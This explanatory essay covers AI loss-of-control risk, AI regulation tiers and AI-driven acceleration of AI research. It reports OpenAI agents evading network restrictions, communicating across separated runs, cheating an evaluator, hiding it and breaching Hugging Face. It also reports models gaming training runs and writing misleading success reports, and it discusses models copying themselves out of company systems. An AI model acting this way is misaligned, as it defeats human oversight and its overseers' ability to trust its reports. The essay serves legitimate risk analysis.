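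The break-in at Hugging Face, which became public two weeks after the UN report came out, tested these descriptions. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions and communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody directed the individual steps. This account comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which presents the panel's first thematic brief.

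OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the attack to July 11–13 and says OpenAI failed to notice it for days. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and disclosed it on July 16. The known damage was small. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face reported that the agent had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. The company had found no sign of changes to its public models but was still checking whether the breach affected customer data.

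The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on September 21, as world leaders gathered in New York. In the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that could lead to loss of control.

- The AI has a misaligned goal.
- It has the capability to pursue that goal.
- Its environment allows it to.

Bengio said that all three conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The list helps with prevention, because a developer can work on an agent's training, its abilities, or the network around it. But it doesn't measure severity, since an agent that met all three conditions might only copy a few passwords, or it might shut down a power grid.

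The conditions also affect one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 10% chance of having a misaligned goal, a 50% chance of being capable enough to act on it, and a 2% chance of being in an environment with a gap. If these were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.1%. But a capable agent is better at finding gaps. If it could find a gap 50% of the time, the chance of all three would be 2.5%, or 25 times as high. The panel likewise warns that greater capability can help misaligned systems find loopholes and conceal what they do.

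The UN panel doesn't estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. It doesn't predict one, nor does it treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. This seems right, because a single break-in shows that a route exists, but not how often agents will take it or how much damage they would do. The panel did make a non-numerical judgement about severity when it compared two explanations of the break-in. It called neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson, but described the concern that current training can give agents goals of their own as "more insidious and grave".

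Whether the event counts as loss of control depends on the definition, and the two documents, produced seven months apart with Bengio leading the work on both, define it differently. The UN brief uses the term for any situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The days when OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing arguably qualify. Under the February definition they don't, because there was a path to regaining control and Hugging Face found it. Two forecasters could therefore agree about what will happen and give very different probabilities for "loss of control".

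Other organisations did classify the event. The OECD lists it as an incident, meaning that harm has happened, rather than a hazard, meaning that harm could happen. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* grades loss of control from Level 0, for normal operation, to Level 5, for a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms, and treats the break-in as documented evidence of a warning sign. An incident can rank low for its damage but high for what it revealed, so a single grade would have to favour one or the other.

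### The EU's tiers for uses

A law has to specify which risks matter most, because a company needs to know whether it may sell a product and what it must do first. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does this mainly by grading uses of AI, and is usually described as having four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, or inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons | Nobody may sell or use AI for this purpose |
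| High risk | Screening job applicants, grading exams, assessing creditworthiness | Risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and other controls |
| Transparency risk | Chatbots and deepfakes | People must be able to learn that AI is involved |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters and most video games | No specific controls |

The Act defines risk much as the international report does, but companies don't calculate that risk to find a system's tier. Legislators did most of the grading in advance by listing uses. Software that screens job applicants is normally high-risk even if it makes few mistakes, although the Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks.

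Listing uses by tier let legislators avoid comparing different kinds of harm. They could put exam grading and water supply management in the same tier without deciding how many unfair grades are as bad as one failure in a water supply. Before adding a use, the European Commission has to consider factors such as how many people the harm could affect, whether they can avoid relying on the system, and how easily someone could correct the outcome, but the Act doesn't say how much weight each factor should get. The tiers record a political agreement about which uses need controls, and they don't rank the uses within a tier.

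An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for listed uses such as hiring now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on August 2, 2028. The amendment also prohibits "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material from December 2, 2026. The law therefore already classes hiring software as high-risk, but the controls attached to that class won't apply until December 2027.

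### Why general-purpose models needed their own category

The Commission's original April 2021 proposal sorted AI by its intended purpose. That doesn't work for a general-purpose model, which might filter spam for one customer and screen job applicants for another. Classifying these models by their riskiest possible use would make all of them high risk, while classifying them by the use their developers advertised would make almost none of them high risk. A model can also do damage before anyone uses it for a purpose the proposal lists, as OpenAI's agents did during testing.

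The final Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models. All developers of these models must document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

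The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations with decimal numbers. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 of these a second, would reach that threshold in about a month. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models trained with less computation or change the threshold.

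The threshold's main advantage is that a developer can calculate how much computing training will use before it knows what the model can do. But computing is only a stand-in for capability, which is only a stand-in for risk, and the computing needed for a given capability falls over time. Bengio and colleagues cite studies suggesting that developers need about three times less computing each year for the same performance, with a plausible range of two to six times. After three years at the central rate, a developer could match a model at the threshold with a 27th of the computing (an eighth or a 216th at the ends of the range), so an equally capable new model could fall well below the threshold. Developers also get a growing share of their improvements from techniques they apply after initial training, so a threshold for total training computing may miss some of the gains.

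The threshold also fails to distinguish frontier models from one another. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Frontier developers have since trained models with far more computing power, so the Act puts a model that can barely find a software flaw in the same systemic-risk category as one that can break into a hardened network.

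### Tiers inside the systemic-risk category

Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance in another way. The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to examine four risks in every model with systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks.

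For each of the four, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities. It may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, include a safety margin, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier already reached.

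Requiring companies to define a tier their models haven't reached is sensible because it makes them describe the next danger in advance. The forecast is useful for a similar reason, although fast progress could quickly make it wrong. But each company defines its own tiers, so one company's second tier may describe a much more dangerous model than another's. The EU has made tiers part of compliance, but they aren't comparable across companies, so regulators will have to compare the tiers' descriptions rather than their numbers.

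The Act and the Code mention self-improvement, but neither grades it separately. The Act's preamble lists models that copy themselves or train other models as examples of systemic risks. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a capability that can contribute to such risks, but does not include it among the four risks that always need tiers. A company can deal with self-improvement under loss of control, as OpenAI does in its Frontier Governance Framework. A company that treated it as ordinary software engineering might notice the danger only when a more capable model crossed the threshold for a different risk.

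### China's grading principles

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025 by the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, classifies AI risks and sets out principles for grading them. It can guide later standards and regulations, but it isn't a law and imposes no penalties. Its taxonomy separates risks inherent in the technology, such as flaws in models and data, from risks that arise when people use it and from wider effects on society. The last group includes the risk that AI could acquire resources, replicate itself and compete with people for control.

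An appendix sets out five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. The level depends on three things.

- **Application scenario:** where people use the system and what could go wrong there.
- **Level of intelligence:** how capable and autonomous the system is.
- **Scale of application:** how widely people use it.

The Chinese scheme can distinguish cases that the EU's tiers for uses treat alike. Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic assistant on 200 patients, and a health ministry then introduces it nationwide. The EU tier would normally stay the same because the use has not changed. Under the Chinese principles, the larger scale would be a reason to raise the level, as would replacing the assistant with one that could order treatment without a doctor.

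Because the Chinese scheme considers a system's level of intelligence, it can also account for self-improvement. An assessor could raise a system's grade if it became more capable, even if its use and number of users stayed the same. But the appendix contains principles and no formula, so it is unclear whether a very capable system with a hundred users is riskier than a simple one with a hundred million. Two ministries could apply the scheme in good faith and assign different grades, as with the risk matrices that Cox criticised.

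### What readers infer when nobody ranks

Neither international report explains why it doesn't rank the risks, but there are good reasons not to. To rank them, members from very different political systems would have to agree on the relative importance of deaths, privacy and democratic rights. In its disclaimer, the UN panel describes its report as a broad consensus and doesn't expect every member to endorse every point. Some members would plausibly have refused to sign a numbered ranking, though no document shows that anyone proposed one. Leaving the order open also avoids overstating what is known, since the experts who disagreed about loss of control in 2025 had no shared estimate to report.

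Readers tend to infer a ranking of risks even when a report doesn't give one, as happened with the UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) asked why the panel took up this incident before all others. They inferred from the choice and its framing that the panel was elevating "abstract risks" of losing control of models and sidelining corporate liability.

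Their reading has some support. In July, the panel listed the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance as examples of topics for future briefs, but not loss of control. But it had also promised briefs on pressing issues "as they arise", and the break-in became public only after the July report. The panel may have chosen the break-in because it was new, well documented and likely to interest the leaders gathering in New York. The complaint about corporate responsibility is also only partly fair, since the panel described neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson in its press release. The panel's motives would have been easier to judge if it had published a rule for choosing topics.

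News coverage of the July report shows how much such inferences can differ. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) put the worst outcome in the headline, although the panel's summary of risks begins with harms that are already happening. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) led with the report's release and its aim of informing governments. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* opened with the danger that countries won't share the benefits fairly.

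The Jerusalem Post gave one article two titles. One was about AI outpacing scientific understanding, and the other was *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, which looks like a garbled version of Bengio's statement that science can't guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm. Apart from that title, each outlet's coverage had support in the report. But ministers who each read only one of these stories could come away with different ideas of what the UN's scientists considered most important.

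Readers could also easily mistake a numbered list for a ranking. The e-mc2.gr article on the 2025 edition numbered the risks, with loss of control third, after the environment, but the numbers came from the article and not from the scientists.

Critics also dispute that declining to judge makes a report neutral. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it, and that leaving them out is a political choice. The objection applies to risk categories as well. If a report classifies an accident as a malfunction, readers will probably look for a technical fix, while a category for company negligence would suggest liability. A ranking wouldn't solve this problem, because it would need categories too.

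The reports could give more guidance on priorities without ranking every risk. They could grade severity, likelihood and the quality of the evidence separately, as Willis and colleagues did for six hazards. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already uses defined terms for likelihood, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. Where experts disagree too much to settle on one term, a report could give the range of their views and the reasons for it.

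Reports could also state which judgements depend on how fast AI improves. The February finding that AI lacked the capabilities for loss of control described the systems of the time, and Bengio and colleagues named relevant abilities that were improving, such as autonomous operation. Reports could list the test results that would prompt a review of such a finding, so that governments would know when to stop relying on it.

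## How AI that helps build AI speeds up progress

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that there was little empirical understanding of the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Since then, researchers have worked out under what conditions such a loop would keep accelerating, and AI developers have published figures on how much of their research AI does.

A company can use an AI model to write code, run experiments and fix faults while it builds the next model. The next model then arrives sooner or turns out better, and can do a larger share of the work on its successor. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls the extreme case an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of advances into months or less. The paper's 22 authors include university researchers and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

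One estimate treats AI that helps build AI as growth in a company's research workforce. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and AI agents have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to one working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. A tenfold error either way would put the total between 2 million and 200 million. Frontier companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI matches expert researchers and costs no more to run than it does now.

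Better AI can also help design better chips, but factories take years to build and equip. A company can use a software improvement in its research almost at once, so the debate is mostly about software.

### Assistance, automated tasks and full automation

AI can contribute to research in three ways, with very different effects on speed. With assistance, a person does the task with help from AI, such as code suggestions. With task automation, AI completes whole tasks, while people choose the tasks and judge the results. With full automation, AI does everything, including deciding what to study.

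Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote more than 80% of its approved code by May 2026. But by August, AI was completing only 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with no more than high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. The second figure is more relevant to how much AI speeds up AI development, since writing code is only part of research.

Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each. OpenAI sorted its agents' work into Epoch AI's six broad phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. In September 2026, it reported that use of the agents had grown in every phase since January, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of what they produced.

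The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol, given a brief prompt, found training settings, selected chips and ran the script for Luna's post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training. This automated part of the work of building a model, but running a training script is a much smaller achievement than inventing a better way to train.

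### A simple model of the loop

In one simple model, whether full automation causes runaway progress depends on a single number, r. The model assumes that AI does all the research, and that the amount it does each month is proportional to its software capability. Capability here means something like efficiency, such as how little computing a developer needs to reach a given level of performance, so doubling it doesn't make a system twice as intelligent. The number r is how many times capability doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

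If r is 2, doubling capability requires only 1.41 times as much total effort (the square root of 2). Each doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much new work as the one before. But the AI workforce is now twice as productive, so the doubling takes only 71% as long (1.41 ÷ 2). In general, each doubling takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the previous one. The table shows the results in months if the first doubling takes 8 months.

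| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

When r is 1, the growing workforce exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so progress is still exponential but its growth rate stays constant. When r is 0.5, progress slows down even if AI does all the research, so full automation alone doesn't guarantee an explosion.

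The model can't hold forever, because with r at 2, doubling times shrink so quickly that capability would become infinite after about 27 months. It is still useful for showing whether the loop speeds up or slows down, and perhaps for estimating the first few doublings.

### Estimates of r

The best-known estimates come from a 2025 analysis by Ho and Whitfill, who compared past progress in three subfields of AI research with the research labour behind it. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all in the range where progress accelerates. But the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last excludes a feedback loop that fades.

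Chan and colleagues averaged the estimates and got an r of about 1.4. Starting from a current doubling time of 4.5 months for software efficiency in training, they calculated that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

This result also assumes, optimistically, that adding researchers speeds up progress more than proportionally. In the averaged estimates, twice as many researchers make progress about 2.6 times as fast at any given moment. But Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort as a reason to expect a less than proportional gain. If twice as many researchers made progress only twice as fast, and r stayed the same, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. That is still very fast, so the value of r matters more than this correction.

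The true r may be lower than these estimates, because computing power grew quickly during the period they cover and some of the progress attributed to research may have come from larger computers. It may also be higher, because the estimates mostly leave out post-training and better tools for agents, which have improved AI models a great deal. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting people who had published papers, which could bias the result either way. Chan and colleagues also point out that economists have tested models of this kind on growth of a few percent a year, far slower than an intelligence explosion.

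### Burtsev's threshold

The simple model assumes full automation, which AI developers haven't reached yet. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) asks when the loop becomes self-amplifying while people are still part of it. His threshold number, χa/σ, has three parts.

- **Gain (a):** how much a small improvement in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way.
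- **Closure (χ):** the fraction of that gain, from 0 to 1, that gets through the development process. A company loses some of it when AI's ideas fail evaluation, wait for human review or never make it into the next model.
- **Hardening (σ):** how quickly further progress gets harder as capability rises.

The number works much like the reproduction number of an epidemic, the average number of people each patient infects. Above 1, an improvement leads to larger improvements in later rounds of development. Below 1, its effects shrink with each round, although they can still add up to a lot of progress. If none of the potential gain is lost along the way, the number equals r in the simple model. If r is 1.4, more than 71% of the potential gain would have to be kept for improvements to grow from round to round.

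This is why the change doesn't have to come at any particular capability level. Suppose two companies have the same model, with a gain of 1.5 and a hardening of 1. One company tests and adopts AI's ideas efficiently and keeps 80% of the gain, so its number is 1.2. The other keeps 40%, so its number is 0.6. Only the first company has a self-amplifying loop, but the second could cross the threshold by clearing its backlog of reviews, without training a more capable model.

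Speed is a poor guide to whether a company has crossed the threshold. Hiring more people or buying more computers speeds up progress, but in Burtsev's basic model it brings the gains and the rising difficulty forward equally, so the number stays the same. A loop just above the threshold amplifies so slowly at first that it would look like ordinary progress. Telling the two apart would require measuring the gains and the rising difficulty over several generations of models.

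Burtsev ran scenarios with different strengths of feedback. He measured how long AI took to reach two illustrative levels on his capability scale, which he labelled artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI).

| Gain (a) | Threshold number at the start | Years to AGI | Further years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
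| 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Burtsev took the 24 years in the top row from surveys of experts and chose the gains to produce different kinds of behaviour, so these aren't forecasts. The two fastest scenarios also start well above the threshold, which assumes that AI research was already self-amplifying in 2026. In the middle row, the number rises only to about 1.06 and drops below 1 again before AGI, yet the feedback still shortens the wait for AGI by 11 years and the wait for ASI by 71 years.

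Companies can also cross the threshold together. Two companies might each get back 0.7 of an improvement from their own work and 0.4 from the other's, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. Neither company's loop sustains itself alone, but their combined return is 1.1. A regulator who examined each company separately would miss the combined effect.

### What OpenAI measured

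Nobody has measured Burtsev's number, but OpenAI has published figures on how often its agents finish research tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026 for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

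The tasks were real requests from OpenAI's researchers, so the figures show more about everyday research than an artificial test would. OpenAI said in September that it used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. It sorted tasks by the estimated time a person would need. The percentages could be skewed if those estimates were wrong, or if some kinds of sessions were more likely to have uncertain outcomes.

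The figures also depend on which tasks researchers give to agents, and the 46% is a share of those tasks, not of all AI research. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks, which would hold the success rate down. They may also learn to stop making requests that waste time, which would push it up.

AI agents' success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. This variation matters because research needs all of its steps. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, adds that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development, even though its heaviest users run up agent bills of $23,000 a day.

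### Inventing a new method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether AI could make a discovery in AI research from start to finish, which is harder than a task of a few hours. The researchers chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper on the technique, 3,000 hours of chip time each and no internet access. Each model had to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one.

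Sol recovered 15% of the human method's gain, while Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Sol's figure was 35% before correcting for its method's much slower training. Sol also seems to have achieved its improvement by copying earlier methods. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups misleadingly suggested success. Such reports reduce closure in Burtsev's sense, because people have to check everything before they can build on it.

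Newer models that had probably seen the paper did better but still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human technique from memory. It still couldn't get the technique's full benefit, which suggests that a lack of ideas is only part of the problem.

This is one experiment on one technique, and the researchers compared the models with a published success, a standard many human projects would also fail to meet. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar outcome from two case studies, in each of which agents had six days to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Agents now seem much better at carrying out research than at producing results that experts would accept.

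### Signs of acceleration at Anthropic

AI might speed up research considerably even if it can't do all of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking for such an effect. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

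METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic's pace without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the old one. But other reasonable choices in the analysis gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

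Readers can't check the most important evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The blogger Mowshowitz concludes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would most need to judge that extrapolation.

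AI could double the pace of progress without causing any further speedup. If it gave every researcher a fixed amount of help, progress would jump to a new speed and stay there. A second speedup, caused by models that the first helped produce, would be stronger evidence that the loop is self-amplifying.

Forecasts based on benchmarks deserve similar caution. Chan and colleagues extrapolate METR's measurements of task length to suggest that AI could complete research projects lasting months by mid-2028. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that, for tasks AI completes 80% of the time, such extrapolations give lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data show and 41 times as long as Google's. Benchmark tasks usually come with clear instructions and a clear test of success, which real research often lacks. Naam's comparison is strong evidence against using benchmark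 task lengths to predict when automation will happen, though OpenAI's success rates doubled in seven months.

### Limited computing power

Even a million AI researchers would have to share the same computers to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the answer depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. If it's a poor substitute, extra thinking without more computers can raise effective research effort only up to a limit.

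Suppose, for illustration, that effective effort is the harmonic mean of thinking and computing, which counts them equally but depends mostly on whichever is scarcer. Ten times as much thinking with the same computing then raises effective effort by a factor of 1.8, and even unlimited thinking only doubles it. The loop would then stall soon after it started, however large the AI workforce was.

The available data are limited and mixed. Chan and colleagues say the data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software wouldn't remove this constraint, because the largest runs would grow too. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might improve those predictions. If small experiments are informative enough, a fixed stock of computers could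 support much more research.

OpenAI's experience in August suggests that computing power is already scarce. After the company restricted work on Astra, the computing power it allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% in a week. Teams shifted work to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for the chips. This doesn't establish how much more they could get from the same chips through better thinking, which the argument depends on.

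### Experiments that take time

A large training run can last three months or more, and adding researchers can't by itself shorten it. With r at 2, the fourth doubling in the simple model takes 2.8 months, so keeping up that pace would soon require results faster than such a run could deliver them.

Burtsev's model puts a limit on this effect. If his threshold number is 2 and an improvement takes six months to feed back into research, the extra capability it produces can't double more than once every six months, however much research the company does. Developers could raise the limit by shortening the delay, either by improving an existing model several times through post-training or by finding ways to train new models with less computing power. Chan and colleagues think both are plausible but say it's unclear how far either can go.

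Waiting for data can also slow the loop. In mathematics and coding, a model can generate its own practice problems and check the answers in seconds. In biology, checking an answer may require waiting for cells to grow. The loop could therefore speed up progress in AI's coding and research skills long before it does the same for medicine.

### Tasks that resist automation

If AI did 90% of research instantly and people did the other 10% at their usual speed, research would go only ten times as fast, because the human work would take as long as before. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its own researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks.

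However, the human share needn't stay fixed. If it fell from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, the maximum speed-up would rise from 10 times to 20 and then to 40. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this decline in its condition for an explosion. New models must keep reducing the set of tasks that only people can do, because running more copies of a model that can't do those tasks isn't enough. Adding copies and reducing that set are separate processes, and the slower one determines whether the loop accelerates.

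A July 2026 paper by Davidson and colleagues, which Chan and colleagues cite, found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome such bottlenecks. But nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult. Choosing what to study is an obvious candidate, because little of OpenAI's agent use is for planning and agents did poorly when asked for original results.

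### Rising difficulty

Researchers can make each discovery only once, and they tend to make the easy ones first. Removing duplicated text from training data and finding a better balance between model size and the amount of data were early, easy improvements. Later gains may take more work. In fields from agriculture to drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has required more and more researchers.

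The estimates of r already account for this, because they compare past progress with the growing effort behind it. A central value above 1 means that, on past evidence, a fully automated workforce would grow faster than the difficulty of making further progress. This argument depends on the estimates, however, and two of the three intervals include values below 1. The past may also be a poor guide if much of the easy progress is over.

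Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because software can't become more efficient without limit. The same happens in Burtsev's model, although a new scientific approach can make more improvements possible and restart the loop. Even a temporary explosion could be very large. If r stayed at 2 for only five doublings, software capability would grow 32-fold in under two years, instead of the more than three years it would take at a steady pace.

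## Why faster self-improvement makes risk tiers unreliable

Rapid progress can make a risk tier unreliable in three ways. A rating can go out of date because the model, or its successor, has crossed a threshold since the last assessment. The type of risk can change from people misusing a model to people losing control of it. And as defences and baselines change, a level that once indicated severe danger can stop indicating the same degree of danger.

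A town that grades flood risk by the height of its river could have all of these problems. Its last reading might be a week old. The main danger might now be a cracked dam upstream, which the river gauge doesn't measure. Or the town might have built flood walls, so a river height that used to flood the high street is now harmless.

### How long a margin lasts

A developer can allow for progress between assessments by acting while its models are still some way below a threshold. If the threshold is m times the latest model's capability, and capability grows by a factor of g each year, this margin lasts log(m)/log(g) years.

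A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives figures for g. Anthropic measures progress by effective scale, which combines the computing power used for training with the efficiency of the algorithms. If each triples in a year, effective scale grows 9-fold. At twice that rate of progress, two years' growth fits into one, so effective scale grows 81-fold (9 × 9). The table shows how long several margins last, in months.

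| Margin | Growth of 9 times a year | Growth of 81 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 4-fold | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| 6-fold | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| 10-fold | 12.6 | 6.3 |

If a developer has a fourfold margin and reviews its models every six months, then at the slower rate they cross the threshold about seven weeks after the next review. At the faster rate, they cross it more than two months before that review. Doubling the rate of progress halves the time any margin lasts. To keep reviewing every six months, the developer would need a ninefold margin, whereas a threefold one would be enough at the slower rate. It would therefore have to pay for safeguards while its models were much further from being dangerous.

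The other option is to review more often, which Anthropic has found difficult. In October 2024 it decided to run comprehensive assessments after every fourfold increase in effective scale, or every six months of improvements made after the main training. The six-month interval had previously been three months, but Anthropic found that this forced its teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones. If effective scale grew 81-fold a year, the fourfold rule alone would require an assessment every 3.8 months, close to the three-month interval that Anthropic had abandoned.

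The size of the margin is also uncertain. Anthropic's earlier testing method included a sixfold buffer, but the company dropped it in the same update because the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to justify a precise figure. If a model is twice as capable as its tests suggest, a fourfold margin is only twofold and lasts half as long.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the evidence in each can be up to 30 days old. The August 2026 report reached that limit, since it came out on August 14 and covered the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If the next report came six months later, readers would by then be relying on evidence seven months old. Effective scale would have grown 3.6-fold in those seven months at the slower rate and 13-fold at the faster one.

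Anthropic's second rule deals with this better. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Even at a rate of 81-fold a year, effective scale grows only about 1.4-fold in 30 days. But the rule works only if Anthropic notices that the risk is significantly greater, which itself takes some assessment.

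A model's rating can also be accurate but understate the overall danger if the company is already using a better model internally. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the US and UK government institutes then assessed models only before external release, and had no way to track models that developers used internally. They also worried about models that are stolen, or that copy themselves out of a company's systems, and then keep improving. A stolen model's rating on the day of the theft could badly understate its danger a year later.

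The formula is only a rough guide, because effective scale is a poor measure of any single dangerous ability. Doubling effective scale doesn't make a model twice as good at hacking. Some abilities may appear suddenly while others hardly change, and a single new model can cross an entire margin. The formula is most useful for checking whether a review interval is plausible.

### The speed so far

The 81-fold figure is an illustration, and nobody has measured growth at that rate. In August 2026 Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR later estimated a 1.9-fold speedup, which is compatible with Anthropic's statement because METR compared Anthropic's pace with its past pace, while Anthropic compared it with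 the pace it would have now without AI. If AI caused 80% of the speedup, as METR tentatively estimated, Anthropic's pace is about 1.6 times what it would be without AI.

If the old rate was a ninefold increase a year, a fourfold margin would last 4.0 months at METR's central estimate, and between 2.7 and 5.0 months across its 95% interval. Six-monthly reviews would be too slow throughout that range. But one of METR's other reasonable analyses gave a speedup of only 1.1 times. The margin would then last 6.9 months, so six-monthly reviews would still be enough.

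Other signs of acceleration are harder to interpret. Anthropic's engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI likewise expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for coding agents, because research has many other bottlenecks.

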